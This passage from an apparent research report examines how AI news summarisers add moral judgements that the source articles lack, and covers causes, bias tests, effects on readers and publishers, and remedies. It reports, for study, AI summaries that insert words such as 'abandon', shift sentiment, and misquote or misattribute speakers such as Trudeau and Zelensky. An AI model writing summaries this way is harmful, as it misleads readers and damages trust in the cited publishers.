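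### Habits from the training texts

A language model learns which words usually accompany a subject. If campaigners and columnists wrote most of the texts about shelter closures in its training data, the model is more likely to use "abandon" in a summary, even when the reporter avoided the word.

There is good evidence that such habits can affect a summary, though it concerns a job title rather than moral wording. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden. They replaced Trump's name with Biden's and ran both versions through four summarisers. "Vice President" appeared more often in the Biden summaries, even for articles from 2021, when Biden was president for most of the year. The two versions differed only in the name, so the extra mentions must have come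 from the summarisers. Three of the four had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, when Biden was vice president for most of the period.

These summarisers predate today's chat models, which may follow an article more closely. When Greco and colleagues asked for ordinary revisions and rewrites, non-moral texts stayed non-moral, so habit did not usually override the source. If habit is an important cause, added moral wording should be concentrated in summaries about subjects that people often moralise about, such as homelessness and war, and be rare in those about bond yields.

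### Rewards for a verdict

After chat models learn from text, people usually rate or compare their answers, and the models learn to give the kind of answer people prefer. Raters may like answers that end with a thoughtful remark. If so, a model could learn to end a summary with a moral that the journalist did not draw.

This kind of training seems to affect moral vocabulary. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares models' explanations of their answers to moral dilemmas. Models trained on human preferences used a wider range of words about rights, dignity and fairness than models without that training or models tuned for programming, regardless of size. Training without human raters may have a similar effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model was trained on moral dilemmas using rewards it generated itself. Its answers changed from exploratory analysis to categorical verdicts,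 and used "must" more often and "because" less often.

Unlike a news summary, though, a moral dilemma calls for moral language. Fiction may be a better comparison, since a story can end without a lesson. *Fabula* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which writers complained of "overly moralistic and predictable endings" in stories by language models. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in such stories reached a definite conclusion more often than characters in human stories. They were also more likely to fit an archetype, which the researchers think helps to convey a moral. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that Carrasco-Farre (2024) found more moral language in a model's persuasive arguments than in people's.

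The results of the newer retelling experiment are more mixed. One of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts described three views on data privacy without favouring any. Over 100 retellings, the share of instructional language, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", rose from 1.1% to 3.1%, but a score for advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 out of 5. The later retellings contained more advice on how to approach the issue but little argument for any one view.

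The researchers also wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job, each with a different emotion, and had a language model classify the retellings. Moral disgust almost disappeared. After 10 retellings, 16% of the disgusted posts were still classified as disgusted, and after 100, 4% were, while 94% of the angry posts were still angry at the end. A final request to share the text with a human reader made 37% of the angry posts and 55% of the anxious ones hopeful. In a related test, a purely factual version of the post became even flatter.

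So if training rewards an evaluative ending, that ending may be encouraging more often than condemning. A typical closing line would be "The decision underlines the need for compassionate solutions", which is still a moral addition. But these retellings came from a single model, and none of the studies shows that raters prefer summaries with a moral. A fairer test would compare the closing sentences of summaries the same model wrote before and after this training.

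### Moral concepts inside models

Some developers release a model both before and after the later training. Researchers have used such pairs to look for moral concepts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven pairs. They gave each model short scenarios that each violated one moral foundation, and calculated a direction for every foundation. For care, the formula is:

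v = mean(h for care scenarios) − mean(h for other scenarios)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model when it reaches the last token of a scenario. The researchers checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and found that the models separated the foundations much as people do. They also added a multiple of v to the activations while a model was answering moral questions. Its answers shifted predictably, which shows that the direction influences its output. These directions existed before the later training, which altered some of them.

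In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, using only the activations of three models that had not had the later training. The sentences came in 240 pairs, matched for length, structure and topic. The directions that the classifiers found for different moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represented the foundations as distinct but related, and this structure appeared early in their training on text. However, each classifier learned from only 32 pairs.

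Such methods may partly detect cue words instead of moral content, a possibility that *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) investigates in 14 models. The study also measured the effects of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, on moral sentences before and after the later training. The heads' relative shares of the effect changed little. The total effect fell by 13% to 48% in four small models and changed in no consistent direction in three larger ones. This gives little support to the idea that later training makes models more moralistic, although a model could respond less strongly to moral sentences internally and still write them more often.

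All three studies concern models that process moral sentences or answer moral questions, and none measured activations while a model wrote a summary. Researchers could track activation along the care direction as a model summarises the shelter vote, to see whether it rises just before "abandon". That would show when the model began to treat the vote as a moral matter, but it would not explain why.

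### Whose morality?

Another approach is to ask models for moral judgements directly. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. Kirgis compared the ratings with those a representative sample of Americans gave in a 2015 study.

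On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Larger and more capable models generally differed more from the human average. Kirgis cannot say which stage of training caused these differences. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

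If the ratings carried over to summaries, models would add "cruel" and "unfair" more readily than "disloyal". But when the small models that Greco and colleagues tested continued neutral texts, they added mostly wording about authority and loyalty. The two studies used different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it writes. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models generally prioritise fairness and avoiding harm, but that their moral answers are often inconsistent and vary with the prompt and the language.

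Liscio and colleagues worry that moral additions could spread the outlook of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations, because most training data comes from them. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), which compares models' moral answers in several languages, suggests that the models were more stable in English because English dominates the training data. The concern is reasonable, but "Western" is too broad for the pattern Kirgis found. Kirgis compared models with Americans, and a model that had simply absorbed average American morality would have matched them. The summary study can't settle the question either, because it used mostly American news.

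### Noise or bias?

Liscio and colleagues suspect "internal moral biases", but a bias needs a consistent direction, such as a tendency to blame one party more than another for the same act. If a model describes one shelter closure as heartless and the next as prudent, with no pattern, its additions are noise. The experts' labels don't show who was blamed in a summary, so they can't be used to tell bias from noise.

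Models' moral judgements are noisy. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), small edits meant to push models towards blaming the narrator of a personal dispute changed 10–12% of their verdicts, and edits in the other direction changed 9–11%. Different models also draw different lessons from the same news. For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each article in a collection, then ranked the keywords from each model's answers. The overlap between the two top-ten lists was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

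Summaries also don't consistently make the news sound worse. For the news interviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries made a neutral interview negative and 8.9% to 13.1% made a negative interview neutral, depending on the model.

In other experiments, changing the people or countries did shift the models' judgements in a consistent direction. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) used posts about personal disputes, rewritten to change the characters' genders and as little else as possible. The models treated women more favourably when assigning blame. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) includes a similar test with competing national accounts of events. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the Chinese account to the British one, but when the researchers substituted the countries' names, its choices split almost evenly.

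### Swapping the actors

The same method could separate noise from bias in summaries. In one version of a neutral report, a Democratic majority on the council would vote to close the shelter, and in the other, a Republican majority would. Everything else should stay the same, including the name of the newspaper, because the stated source could also affect the summary. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed less with a text when they were told that someone from China had written it.

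Each version would go to several models, several times with a plain prompt and several times with a preservation prompt. Some pairs should use invented parties, to show how much judgement the models add when they have no associations with the names. Labellers should see "Party X" and "Party Y" in the summaries, so that their own sympathies don't affect the result.

Only pairs in which a model blames one party but not the other help to show bias, and noise would split them about evenly. If a summariser adds blame to 3% of passages, about 58 of every 1,000 pairs would differ in this way. Chance could easily split those 58 pairs 31 to 27, but it would produce a split as uneven as 40 to 18 less than 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a two-to-one bias, researchers would need about 1,200 pairs, and for a 60–40 bias about 3,300. Running the same pair again helps less than adding a new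 passage. Researchers would also need to count praise separately.

A lopsided result across several subjects would justify calling the model biased, though it would not show which stage of training caused the bias. The test would also miss a model that used condemning language about every closure, whoever voted for it. Comparing summaries of reports on opposite decisions, such as closing a shelter and opening one, would reveal that kind of bias.

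Researchers have already carried out parts of this experiment. Zhou and Tan swapped politicians in more than 240,000 articles and summarised both versions. They found that the three summarisers that write new sentences named Trump less often than other presidents in the same articles. However, they counted names and titles, not moral words, and they warn against reading the summaries as "anti-Trump".

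In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) measured judgement more directly, but in legal analyses instead of summaries. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country wrongs another, for example by committing a war crime, and swapped the countries' roles. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored from 0 to 15 how differently each model treated the two countries.

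The researchers also measured noise by rewording the opening line of the prompt without swapping anyone. In scenarios about real rivals, rewording alone produced an average difference of 2.54 points, compared with 3.78 after a swap, so about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary inconsistency. Loaded language was more sensitive to the countries involved. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 3, roughly doubled from 0.30 after rewording to 0.62 after a swap.

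Many of the differences had a clear direction. Of the comparisons between Russia and Ukraine, 176 favoured Ukraine, 28 favoured Russia and 48 favoured neither. Israel was favoured over Iran by 171 to 22, and the United States over China by 154 to 48. Some of this depended on the judge, Claude, knowing which countries it was comparing. In a smaller sample, the share of one-sided results that favoured Iran rose from 13% to 36% when Abboud and colleagues hid the names. Even with two invented countries, Aurelia was favoured over Ferrum in 76% of the one-sided comparisons. The researchers suspect that the invented names have connotations, so a test on summaries should use several invented pairs as controls.

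## What added moral wording does to readers and news publishers

Suppose a resident reads in an AI summary that the council voted "to abandon homeless people at the Mill Street shelter", with the local newspaper cited as the source. The added word "abandon" does harm only if she takes the summary as the newspaper's account, doesn't open the article, and thinks worse of the council than she would have after reading the reporter's own words. She may also conclude that the newspaper has taken sides. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of how often people see AI summaries, trust them and read no further. There is much less evidence about how added moral wording affects their judgement.

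### How many people see AI summaries

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of people in nine countries, including Argentina, France, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen AI answers or summaries in a search engine during the previous week. A fifth had seen an AI-written news summary in bullet points. Far fewer people seek out such summaries. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% use AI for news, up from 3% in 2024.

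In August 2026, 59% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy cautions that people may simply have become better at noticing them.

Many of these summaries are not about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google turns off its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for some news searches, particularly those about breaking stories. Someone who searches for the Mill Street vote on the night it happens may therefore see only links, then get a summary a month later when she looks up why the shelter closed. The same chapter, which covers more countries, reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week. About a third of those users,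 or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, ask for summaries. Most exposure to AI summaries is therefore incidental, and people who see them this way have not chosen the prompt and may not think about who wrote the summary.

### Whose word readers take it for

People who use AI for news trust it much more than people who don't. In the Reuters Institute chapter, 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Simon gives a higher figure, 72%, for people in the nine countries who had used AI for news. The two sources cover different countries, and people probably rate answers they have chosen to use more highly than chatbot news in general. In *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a 2025 survey by the BBC and Ipsos, just over a third of UK adults fully trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

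Part of this trust seems to come from the publisher. The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in the UK about AI answers that cite a news brand. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90% of people who completely trusted the brand trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who had no view of the brand either way and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. Some people are more trusting in general, which would produce a similar pattern, and the association has an interest in showing that AI companies depend on its members. But *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that adding references significantly increased trust in AI search results. If a newspaper's name makes a summary more believable, it does so for added moral wording such as "abandon" as much as for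 facts such as the 7–4 vote.

### Who opens the article

A reader who opened the article would see that the reporter wrote "close". Across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute chapter, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These percentages include people who never use the service. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, a little over four in ten said they always or often click through.

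The British study, reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), found that a Google AI Overview reduced people's likelihood of clicking through to a source by 18%. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

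People's reports of how often they click are not very reliable, since checking a source sounds responsible. Fewer studies measure behaviour directly, but they also suggest that AI summaries reduce visits to sources. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found fewer clicks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate that Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

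Readers skipped articles long before AI summaries existed. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites one study's estimate that 59% of links shared on Twitter were never clicked, and another's finding that people forwarded about 75% of news links on Facebook without opening them first. AI summaries make this habit easier, and they give readers more text to form an opinion from than a headline does.

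The readers who do click may be the most likely to notice an added judgement. In the Reuters Institute chapter, chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. But opening the article may not fully correct the first impression. Feroz and Kunst also cite experiments in which headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even when they read the whole article. A loaded summary could plausibly have the same effect.

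### An article rewritten in an extreme tone

In *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues at the University of Delaware tested loaded wording in news rewritten by AI. They used one article about American emergency managers who no longer expect to rely on federal disaster aid. Language models produced four versions of it, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided coverage. In August 2025, 180 American readers each read one of these versions without knowing that AI had altered it, and another 45 read the original.

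For the extreme tone, the models were told to use emotional language. The prompts did not mention morality, but the models made moral judgements anyway, while the neutral versions usually did not contain words such as "irresponsible" and "shameful". The experiment therefore tested a mixture of emotional and moral wording.

Readers of the original rated their disgust at 2.62 on a five-point scale, while readers of the two extreme versions averaged 3.36. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to as much as 3.53. Both differences were statistically significant, but they overstate the effect of tone, because the neutral rewrites also produced more disgust than the original (3.07 and 2.80). The extreme rewrites drew about 0.43 points more disgust than the neutral ones. This is roughly a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary, estimated here from the published averages and test statistic.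 Khatiwada and colleagues report no significant difference in disgust between individual extreme and neutral versions in these first ratings. When readers rated their feelings again after learning that AI had rewritten the article, the balanced extreme version drew significantly more disgust than the one-sided neutral version.

The trust ratings are more worrying because they do not show readers discounting loaded language. The extreme versions scored 5.44 and 5.42 out of 7 for trustworthiness, the neutral versions 5.27 and 5.20, and the original 5.38. None of these differences was significant, so the ratings do not support the abstract's claim that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness. Readers tended to see the extreme versions as slightly more biased, but no comparison between two versions was significant after correction.

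These results come from a single article and 45 people per version, and some participants may have been careless. The researchers discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments because they were irrelevant, copied, too short or apparently written by AI, but kept those participants' ratings. They asked about feelings, bias and trust, but not about how much blame anyone in the article deserved, which a moral addition would be most likely to change.

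### One-sided summaries and opinion

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that used summaries and measured opinions. The 2,004 participants, all American adults, saw an imitation page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, and a control group saw no summary.

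On a six-point scale, people who read a summary of benefits had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the control group's, and people who read a summary of harms had attitudes 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 60th or 40th percentile of the control group. Summaries of harms also had slightly smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

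All the information in the summaries was also in the results below them. The summaries still changed participants' views, even though participants could have read the other side on the same page. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and a reader who has never heard of the Mill Street shelter is in a similar position.

However, Xu and colleagues changed the whole content of the summary, whereas a moral addition may change only one verb in an otherwise accurate summary. They also questioned people immediately afterwards, and the effect may fade within days. A quarter of a standard deviation is therefore probably an overestimate of the effect of adding "abandon". The even larger effect in the shopping experiment by Alessa and colleagues came from extreme cases.

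### Changing a few words

Feroz and Kunst came closer to testing individual words, though they removed moral wording instead of adding it. They had a language model replace emotive and moralised words in opinion headlines from the liberal American channel MSNBC with milder ones. Each of 179 Republicans then read ten headlines, some original and some toned down. The milder wording made no difference to how trustworthy the headlines seemed, whether they appeared to tell the whole story, or how willing people were to consider the opinion.

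In a second experiment, the researchers changed the framing of the issue as well as the words. Conservatives now rated the headlines as more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals did not react against the change. This suggests that a stray adjective matters less than a change in what the story seems to be about. The word "abandon" arguably changes both the wording and the framing, because it presents a budget decision as a failure of duty.

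The first experiment is good evidence that a few loaded words do not always affect trust in a text, but it does not rule out an effect on blame. Its readers already distrusted MSNBC and knew they were reading opinion. Readers have less reason to be wary of a neutral report from a local newspaper.

Older research suggests that small changes in wording can affect blame. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky described accidents either with an agent ("he ripped the costume") or without one ("the costume ripped"). Participants assigned more blame and higher penalties when the wording named an agent, even for a famous incident they could watch on video. Neither wording contains a moral term, so the experiment concerns responsibility rather than judgement. A summary that changes "the shelter will close" to "the council abandoned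 residents" also introduces an agent, and it adds a moral verb.

### Sharing the summary

An added judgement could also reach more people if it makes readers more likely to share the summary. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets.

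Burton, Cruz and Hahn questioned this association in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). It did not appear consistently in other collections of tweets, and a similar analysis could make even the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet look like a cause of retweets. Brady and Van Bavel then ran a preregistered replication and combined the available studies, and they found a smaller but still positive association. All of these studies used tweets that people chose to write, so they can't show that adding "shameful" to a given text would make people share it. A summary in a private chat is also less likely to spread than a tweet.

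### Reasons to expect less harm

AI summaries probably remove more outrage than they add. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the summary features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The summaries were less angry than the original for 56.1% of articles that expressed anger, and angry for only 2.3% of articles that didn't. They also used more neutral language for 34.8% of negative articles and more negative language for 8.8% of neutral ones.

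Most politically neutral articles (94.7%) also received neutral summaries, so 5.3% gained a slant to the left or right. The paper's summary figure for added ideological bias is 2.6%, which appears to be the average of the left and right shares. A language model assigned the labels behind these figures, so some of the apparent additions are probably labelling errors. Anger and slant are also different from moral judgement, although a summary that condemns someone will often contain at least one of them.

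A reader who switches from articles to browser summaries may thus see less angry news overall. That may be somewhat better for public debate, but it does not help the council when a summariser makes a report about it harsher, or correct what the resident now believes about the Mill Street vote. Toning down can also mislead, as the study by Liscio and colleagues showed when summaries made with the plain prompt often lost the articles' moral wording.

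Readers may also trust text less when they know that AI wrote it. In the Delaware experiment, trust fell by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale after readers learned that a language model had modified the article. The drop was small, though, and a reader who distrusts the whole summary may doubt the correct vote count as much as the inaccurate word "abandon".

Human editors add judgement too. A newspaper can print a neutral report under the headline "Council abandons homeless", and readers who see only the headline will get the same impression as from an AI summary that adds the same judgement. No study seems to have counted moral additions in human headlines and AI summaries by the same method, so it is unclear which adds more. That comparison would help show whether AI summaries make news worse. But a newspaper chooses its own headlines, so readers can fairly hold it responsible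 for them.

### What a 0.5% or a 6% rate would mean

The possible harm depends on how often summaries contain a moral addition, which nobody has measured well. The illustration below compares rates of 0.5% and 6%. The higher rate is the share of assistants' answers that contained significant editorialisation in the broadcasters' audit, counting opinions of every kind. The lower rate assumes that one in twelve of those opinions was moral and that summaries editorialise as often as answers do.

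The other numbers are also assumptions. People read 10 million AI news summaries a day. Three quarters of readers do not open the article, which is close to the share of ChatGPT users in the British study who would not click a media link. Half of the readers who do not open it think the added judgement is the newspaper's. One in ten of the readers who make this mistake ends up with a harsher view of somebody than the article would have given them.

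| Per day | 0.5% of summaries | 6% of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries read that contain a moral addition | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| The reader does not open the article | 37,500 | 450,000 |
| The reader takes the judgement for the newspaper's | 18,750 | 225,000 |
| The reader ends up with a harsher view | 1,875 | 22,500 |

This comes to about 680,000 harsher judgements a year at the lower rate and 8.2 million at the higher one. The same people would make many of these judgements, and most would be about things they soon forget.

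Raising the rate from 0.5% to 6% multiplies the result by twelve, but the last two assumptions are pure guesses and could matter even more. If only one in ten readers thought the judgement was the newspaper's, and only one in a hundred of those changed their view, the 6% column would end at 450 a day, less than a quarter of the original result for 0.5%. Measuring the rate precisely would therefore not be enough to show how much harm the added judgements do.

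The average effect on opinion would be tiny at either rate. Even if every addition moved its reader by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average shift across all summaries would be 0.015 standard deviations if 6% of summaries had additions, and about 0.001 if 0.5% did. No ordinary opinion poll could detect that. The harm would be easier to see if the additions were repeatedly about the same party or country, because the small shifts would add up instead of partly cancelling out.

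The effect also depends on whether readers all see the same summary. If 100,000 people read a summary of the Mill Street vote and the rate is 0.5%, software that writes a new summary for each reader would show an added judgement to about 500 of them. If a news app writes one summary for everyone, there is a 1 in 200 chance that all 100,000 will see an added judgement. The expected number is the same, but with a single summary the council and the newspaper would usually be unaffected and would occasionally have to deal with an entire readership that had been misinformed.

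### The newspaper's reputation

Publishers have reason to worry about errors that AI summaries introduce. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained an error, and 35% held the news source responsible. The questions were hypothetical, and people may be more forgiving or less attentive when they encounter a real error.

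The survey asked about errors, but a moral addition often does not look like one. A reader may notice a wrong death toll after seeing the right number elsewhere, but a resident who reads that the council "abandoned" homeless people is unlikely to find out that the reporter wrote "close". She sees no error to forgive or blame on anyone, so she comes to think of the newspaper as one that attacks the council. She may then trust the newspaper's next report less if she supports the council, or like the newspaper more for a position it didn't take if she opposes the council.

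This misunderstanding would be especially damaging for publishers whose readers expect impartiality, such as public broadcasters and news agencies. Many partisans already see balanced coverage as hostile to their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect, and they could cite an added judgement as evidence. The Swedish broadcaster SVT had a similar problem in the audit, when Gemini counted it among Viktor Orbán's critics.

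A newspaper can correct its own headline, but it usually can't correct a summary that an assistant wrote for one person, because it doesn't see it. Referral traffic to leading British publishers fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Reeves. Moral additions did not cause that fall, but it gives readers fewer chances to see what the reporter wrote.

No study seems to have measured whether a moral judgement added to a real summary reduced anyone's trust in a publisher. The evidence for reputational harm comes from what people say they would do and from the link between trust in a brand and trust in answers that cite it.

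### Testing one added word

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of added moral wording. Existing experiments change the tone of a whole article, the selection of facts in a summary or several words in a headline. A direct test would give people one of two summaries of the Mill Street report, identical except that one uses "close the shelter" and the other "abandon homeless people". Both would name the newspaper. The researchers would then ask readers how much blame the council deserves, what the newspaper thinks of the decision and how much they trust the newspaper. They could include a link to the article to see who checks it, and repeat the questions a week later to see whether any effect lasts.

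The researchers would need about 250 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on attitudes in the search experiment. A single word may well have a smaller effect, and detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people per version. They would also need several stories, because "abandon" might affect readers differently from "heartless" or "reckless".

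Simulated readers would be a poor substitute for real ones. When Feroz and Kunst gave six OpenAI models the profiles of their Republican participants, the simulated readers responded clearly to the milder wording that had made no difference to the participants themselves. A researcher relying on such simulations could easily conclude that a single loaded word has a much larger effect than it does.

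## Keeping added judgement out of summaries

A summary can drop an article's moral wording or add its own, and fixing one error may make the other worse. Telling the model to stay neutral makes it less likely to add "abandon", but it may also cut Ruth Adler's "cruel betrayal". If it is told to preserve moral framing, it is more likely to keep Adler's words but may also add "abandon". Anyone choosing a remedy has to decide which error matters more for the article.

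*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) suggests how much of an article's framing a neutral summary can lose. GPT-4o had to decide whether a news article presented a named person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent party. It matched the human label 93% of the time when it read the full article, 95% with a summary written to preserve the framing, and 69% with a neutral summary. The collection includes openly slanted articles, such as one that presents Bill Gates as a corrupt deceiver, so the neutral summaries had a lot of framing to remove. The two-point lead of the framing-preserving summaries over the full articles is probably noise, but it could also mean that those summaries exaggerated the framing, since the prompt asked for emphasis on positive or negative actions.

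A plain prompt is probably enough for an article with little moral wording, such as the short report of the shelter vote or a company's quarterly results. The summary has little moral framing to lose, and the experts in the study by Liscio and colleagues applied the addition label only once to summaries from the plain prompt. When a judgement is the point of the article, as in an opinion column or a report on a court's rebuke of a minister, the summary has to keep the moral framing. A summary of a speech by Adler would be useless if it left out what she thinks of the closure.

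### Forbidding judgements that the article does not make

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Do not praise or blame anyone unless the article does, and say whose judgement it is." No one seems to have published a test of whether this reduces added moral judgement. Researchers have tested similar instructions against other kinds of slant, with disappointing results.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt telling Llama-3-8B that it was an unbiased summariser and should not alter the text's sentiment. The test appears in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, another version of the study of changed sentiment. With the prompt, the share of news interviews whose summaries changed the sentiment fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, or by about nine interviews in 1,000. For product reviews, the share rose from 14.5% to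 15.2%. Both differences could easily be chance.

The researchers also tried making negative words less probable while the model wrote. This cut the changes in reviews to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that relied heavily on the beginning of the text rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. The method would also work poorly for news, because it would make "cruel" less likely even inside Adler's quotation.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested four prompts on summaries that combined several political articles. The prompt with step-by-step instructions to represent every viewpoint in proportion and avoid injecting personal opinions produced the most consistent improvements, but the results still depended on the model. The researchers also compared the sentiment towards the main people and organisations in each summary with the sentiment in the articles. Of their five measures,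 this is the closest to moral addition, since blaming the council would change the sentiment towards it. None of the prompts made much difference to this measure. With these prompts, the summaries also mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles.

These tests used fairly small open models, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better. The sentence takes little effort to add, so it is worth including, but it should not be the only safeguard. It is probably safer to leave out the word "moral", because the models that Greco and colleagues tested added moral wording to neutral texts even though the prompt told them to return such texts unchanged. A second sentence could tell the summariser to stop after the last fact from the article, which would rule out a closing moral.

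### A list of words to keep

The Class prompt gives the summariser a list of the moral words that a separate classifier found in the article. Liscio and colleagues built the classifier by training Llama-3-8B on the 340 EMONA articles they had not set aside for testing. The classifier reads one sentence at a time and labels each token as moral or neutral.

The researchers tried two other designs. A classifier that read whole articles did worse, probably because it had only a few hundred examples to learn from. The other design picked out sentences with moral wording, then looked for the moral words inside them. It was good at picking sentences, with an F1 score of 78.5, but scored 44.2 on the words, slightly below the simpler design's 45.5 in the same trials. On the test articles, the simpler design scored 47.2. With the CoT prompt, the summarisers had to find the words themselves and scored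 between 22.3 and 23.9.

F1 combines precision, the share of listed words that the human annotators also marked, with recall, the share of the annotators' words that made it onto the list:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators marked 22 words in an article, and the classifier lists 16 words, nine of them correctly. Precision is 56%, recall is 41% and F1 is 47%. These list lengths are typical of the study, so a classifier that scores 47.2 misses roughly more than half of the moral words, and nearly half of the words it lists are wrong. A summariser that lists 11 words and gets four right has an F1 of 24%.

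The list is useful despite its errors, because a wrong entry is normally still a word from the article and keeping it does little harm. The crowd workers rated the Class summaries about as highly as those made with the annotators' own list.

However, listing the words to keep mainly prevents loss. It doesn't stop the summariser from adding others, which may be why Oracle still received six addition labels. For an article without moral wording, such as the short Mill Street report, the list should be empty, and including an empty list in a prompt about moral framing encourages the model to add some. Software could avoid this by switching to the plain prompt whenever the classifier finds no moral words.

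Choosing the classifier's settings took only 60 hours on one graphics processor. Labelling the articles takes more work, and a summariser for Finnish or Hindi news would probably need its own equivalent of EMONA.

### Exact quotation with attribution

If a summary quotes Adler exactly and names her, it reports her judgement without adopting it. Quotations make up 9% of the text of the 60 test articles but contain 16% of the words that annotators labelled as moral. The table gives the average number of quotations in each article and in its summaries by Llama-3-70B.

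| Text | Quotations | Quotations with a labelled moral word |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 4.27 | 2.33 |
| Plain summary | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Direct summary | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| CoT summary | 3.98 | 1.73 |
| Oracle summary | 3.30 | 1.82 |
| Class summary | 3.37 | 1.40 |

The three prompts with word lists roughly tripled the number of quotations, although none of them mentions quoting. Crowd workers seem to have valued the result. They gave all the passages they had highlighted an average of 3.15 to 3.40 out of 5, depending on the prompt, but gave highlighted quotations an average of 3.44 to 3.65 when the summary kept a moral word from the quotation.

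A high count can include bad quotations, though. One CoT summary quoted the single words "regrettable" and "negative" from the protesters' statement in the Kyodo News article. A program that searches the article for each quotation would catch invented ones but accept these two, because both words appear in the article. Requiring every quotation to be at least a full clause would have prevented the error, but it would also have ruled out some good short quotations, so a better rule might exclude only single-word quotations.

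The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the EBU and the BBC published with their audit, defines a good quotation as one that has the speaker's exact words in the same order, names the right speaker and is clearly marked as a quotation. ChatGPT failed the first requirement when it quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." It failed the second when it credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", which was his economy minister's description.

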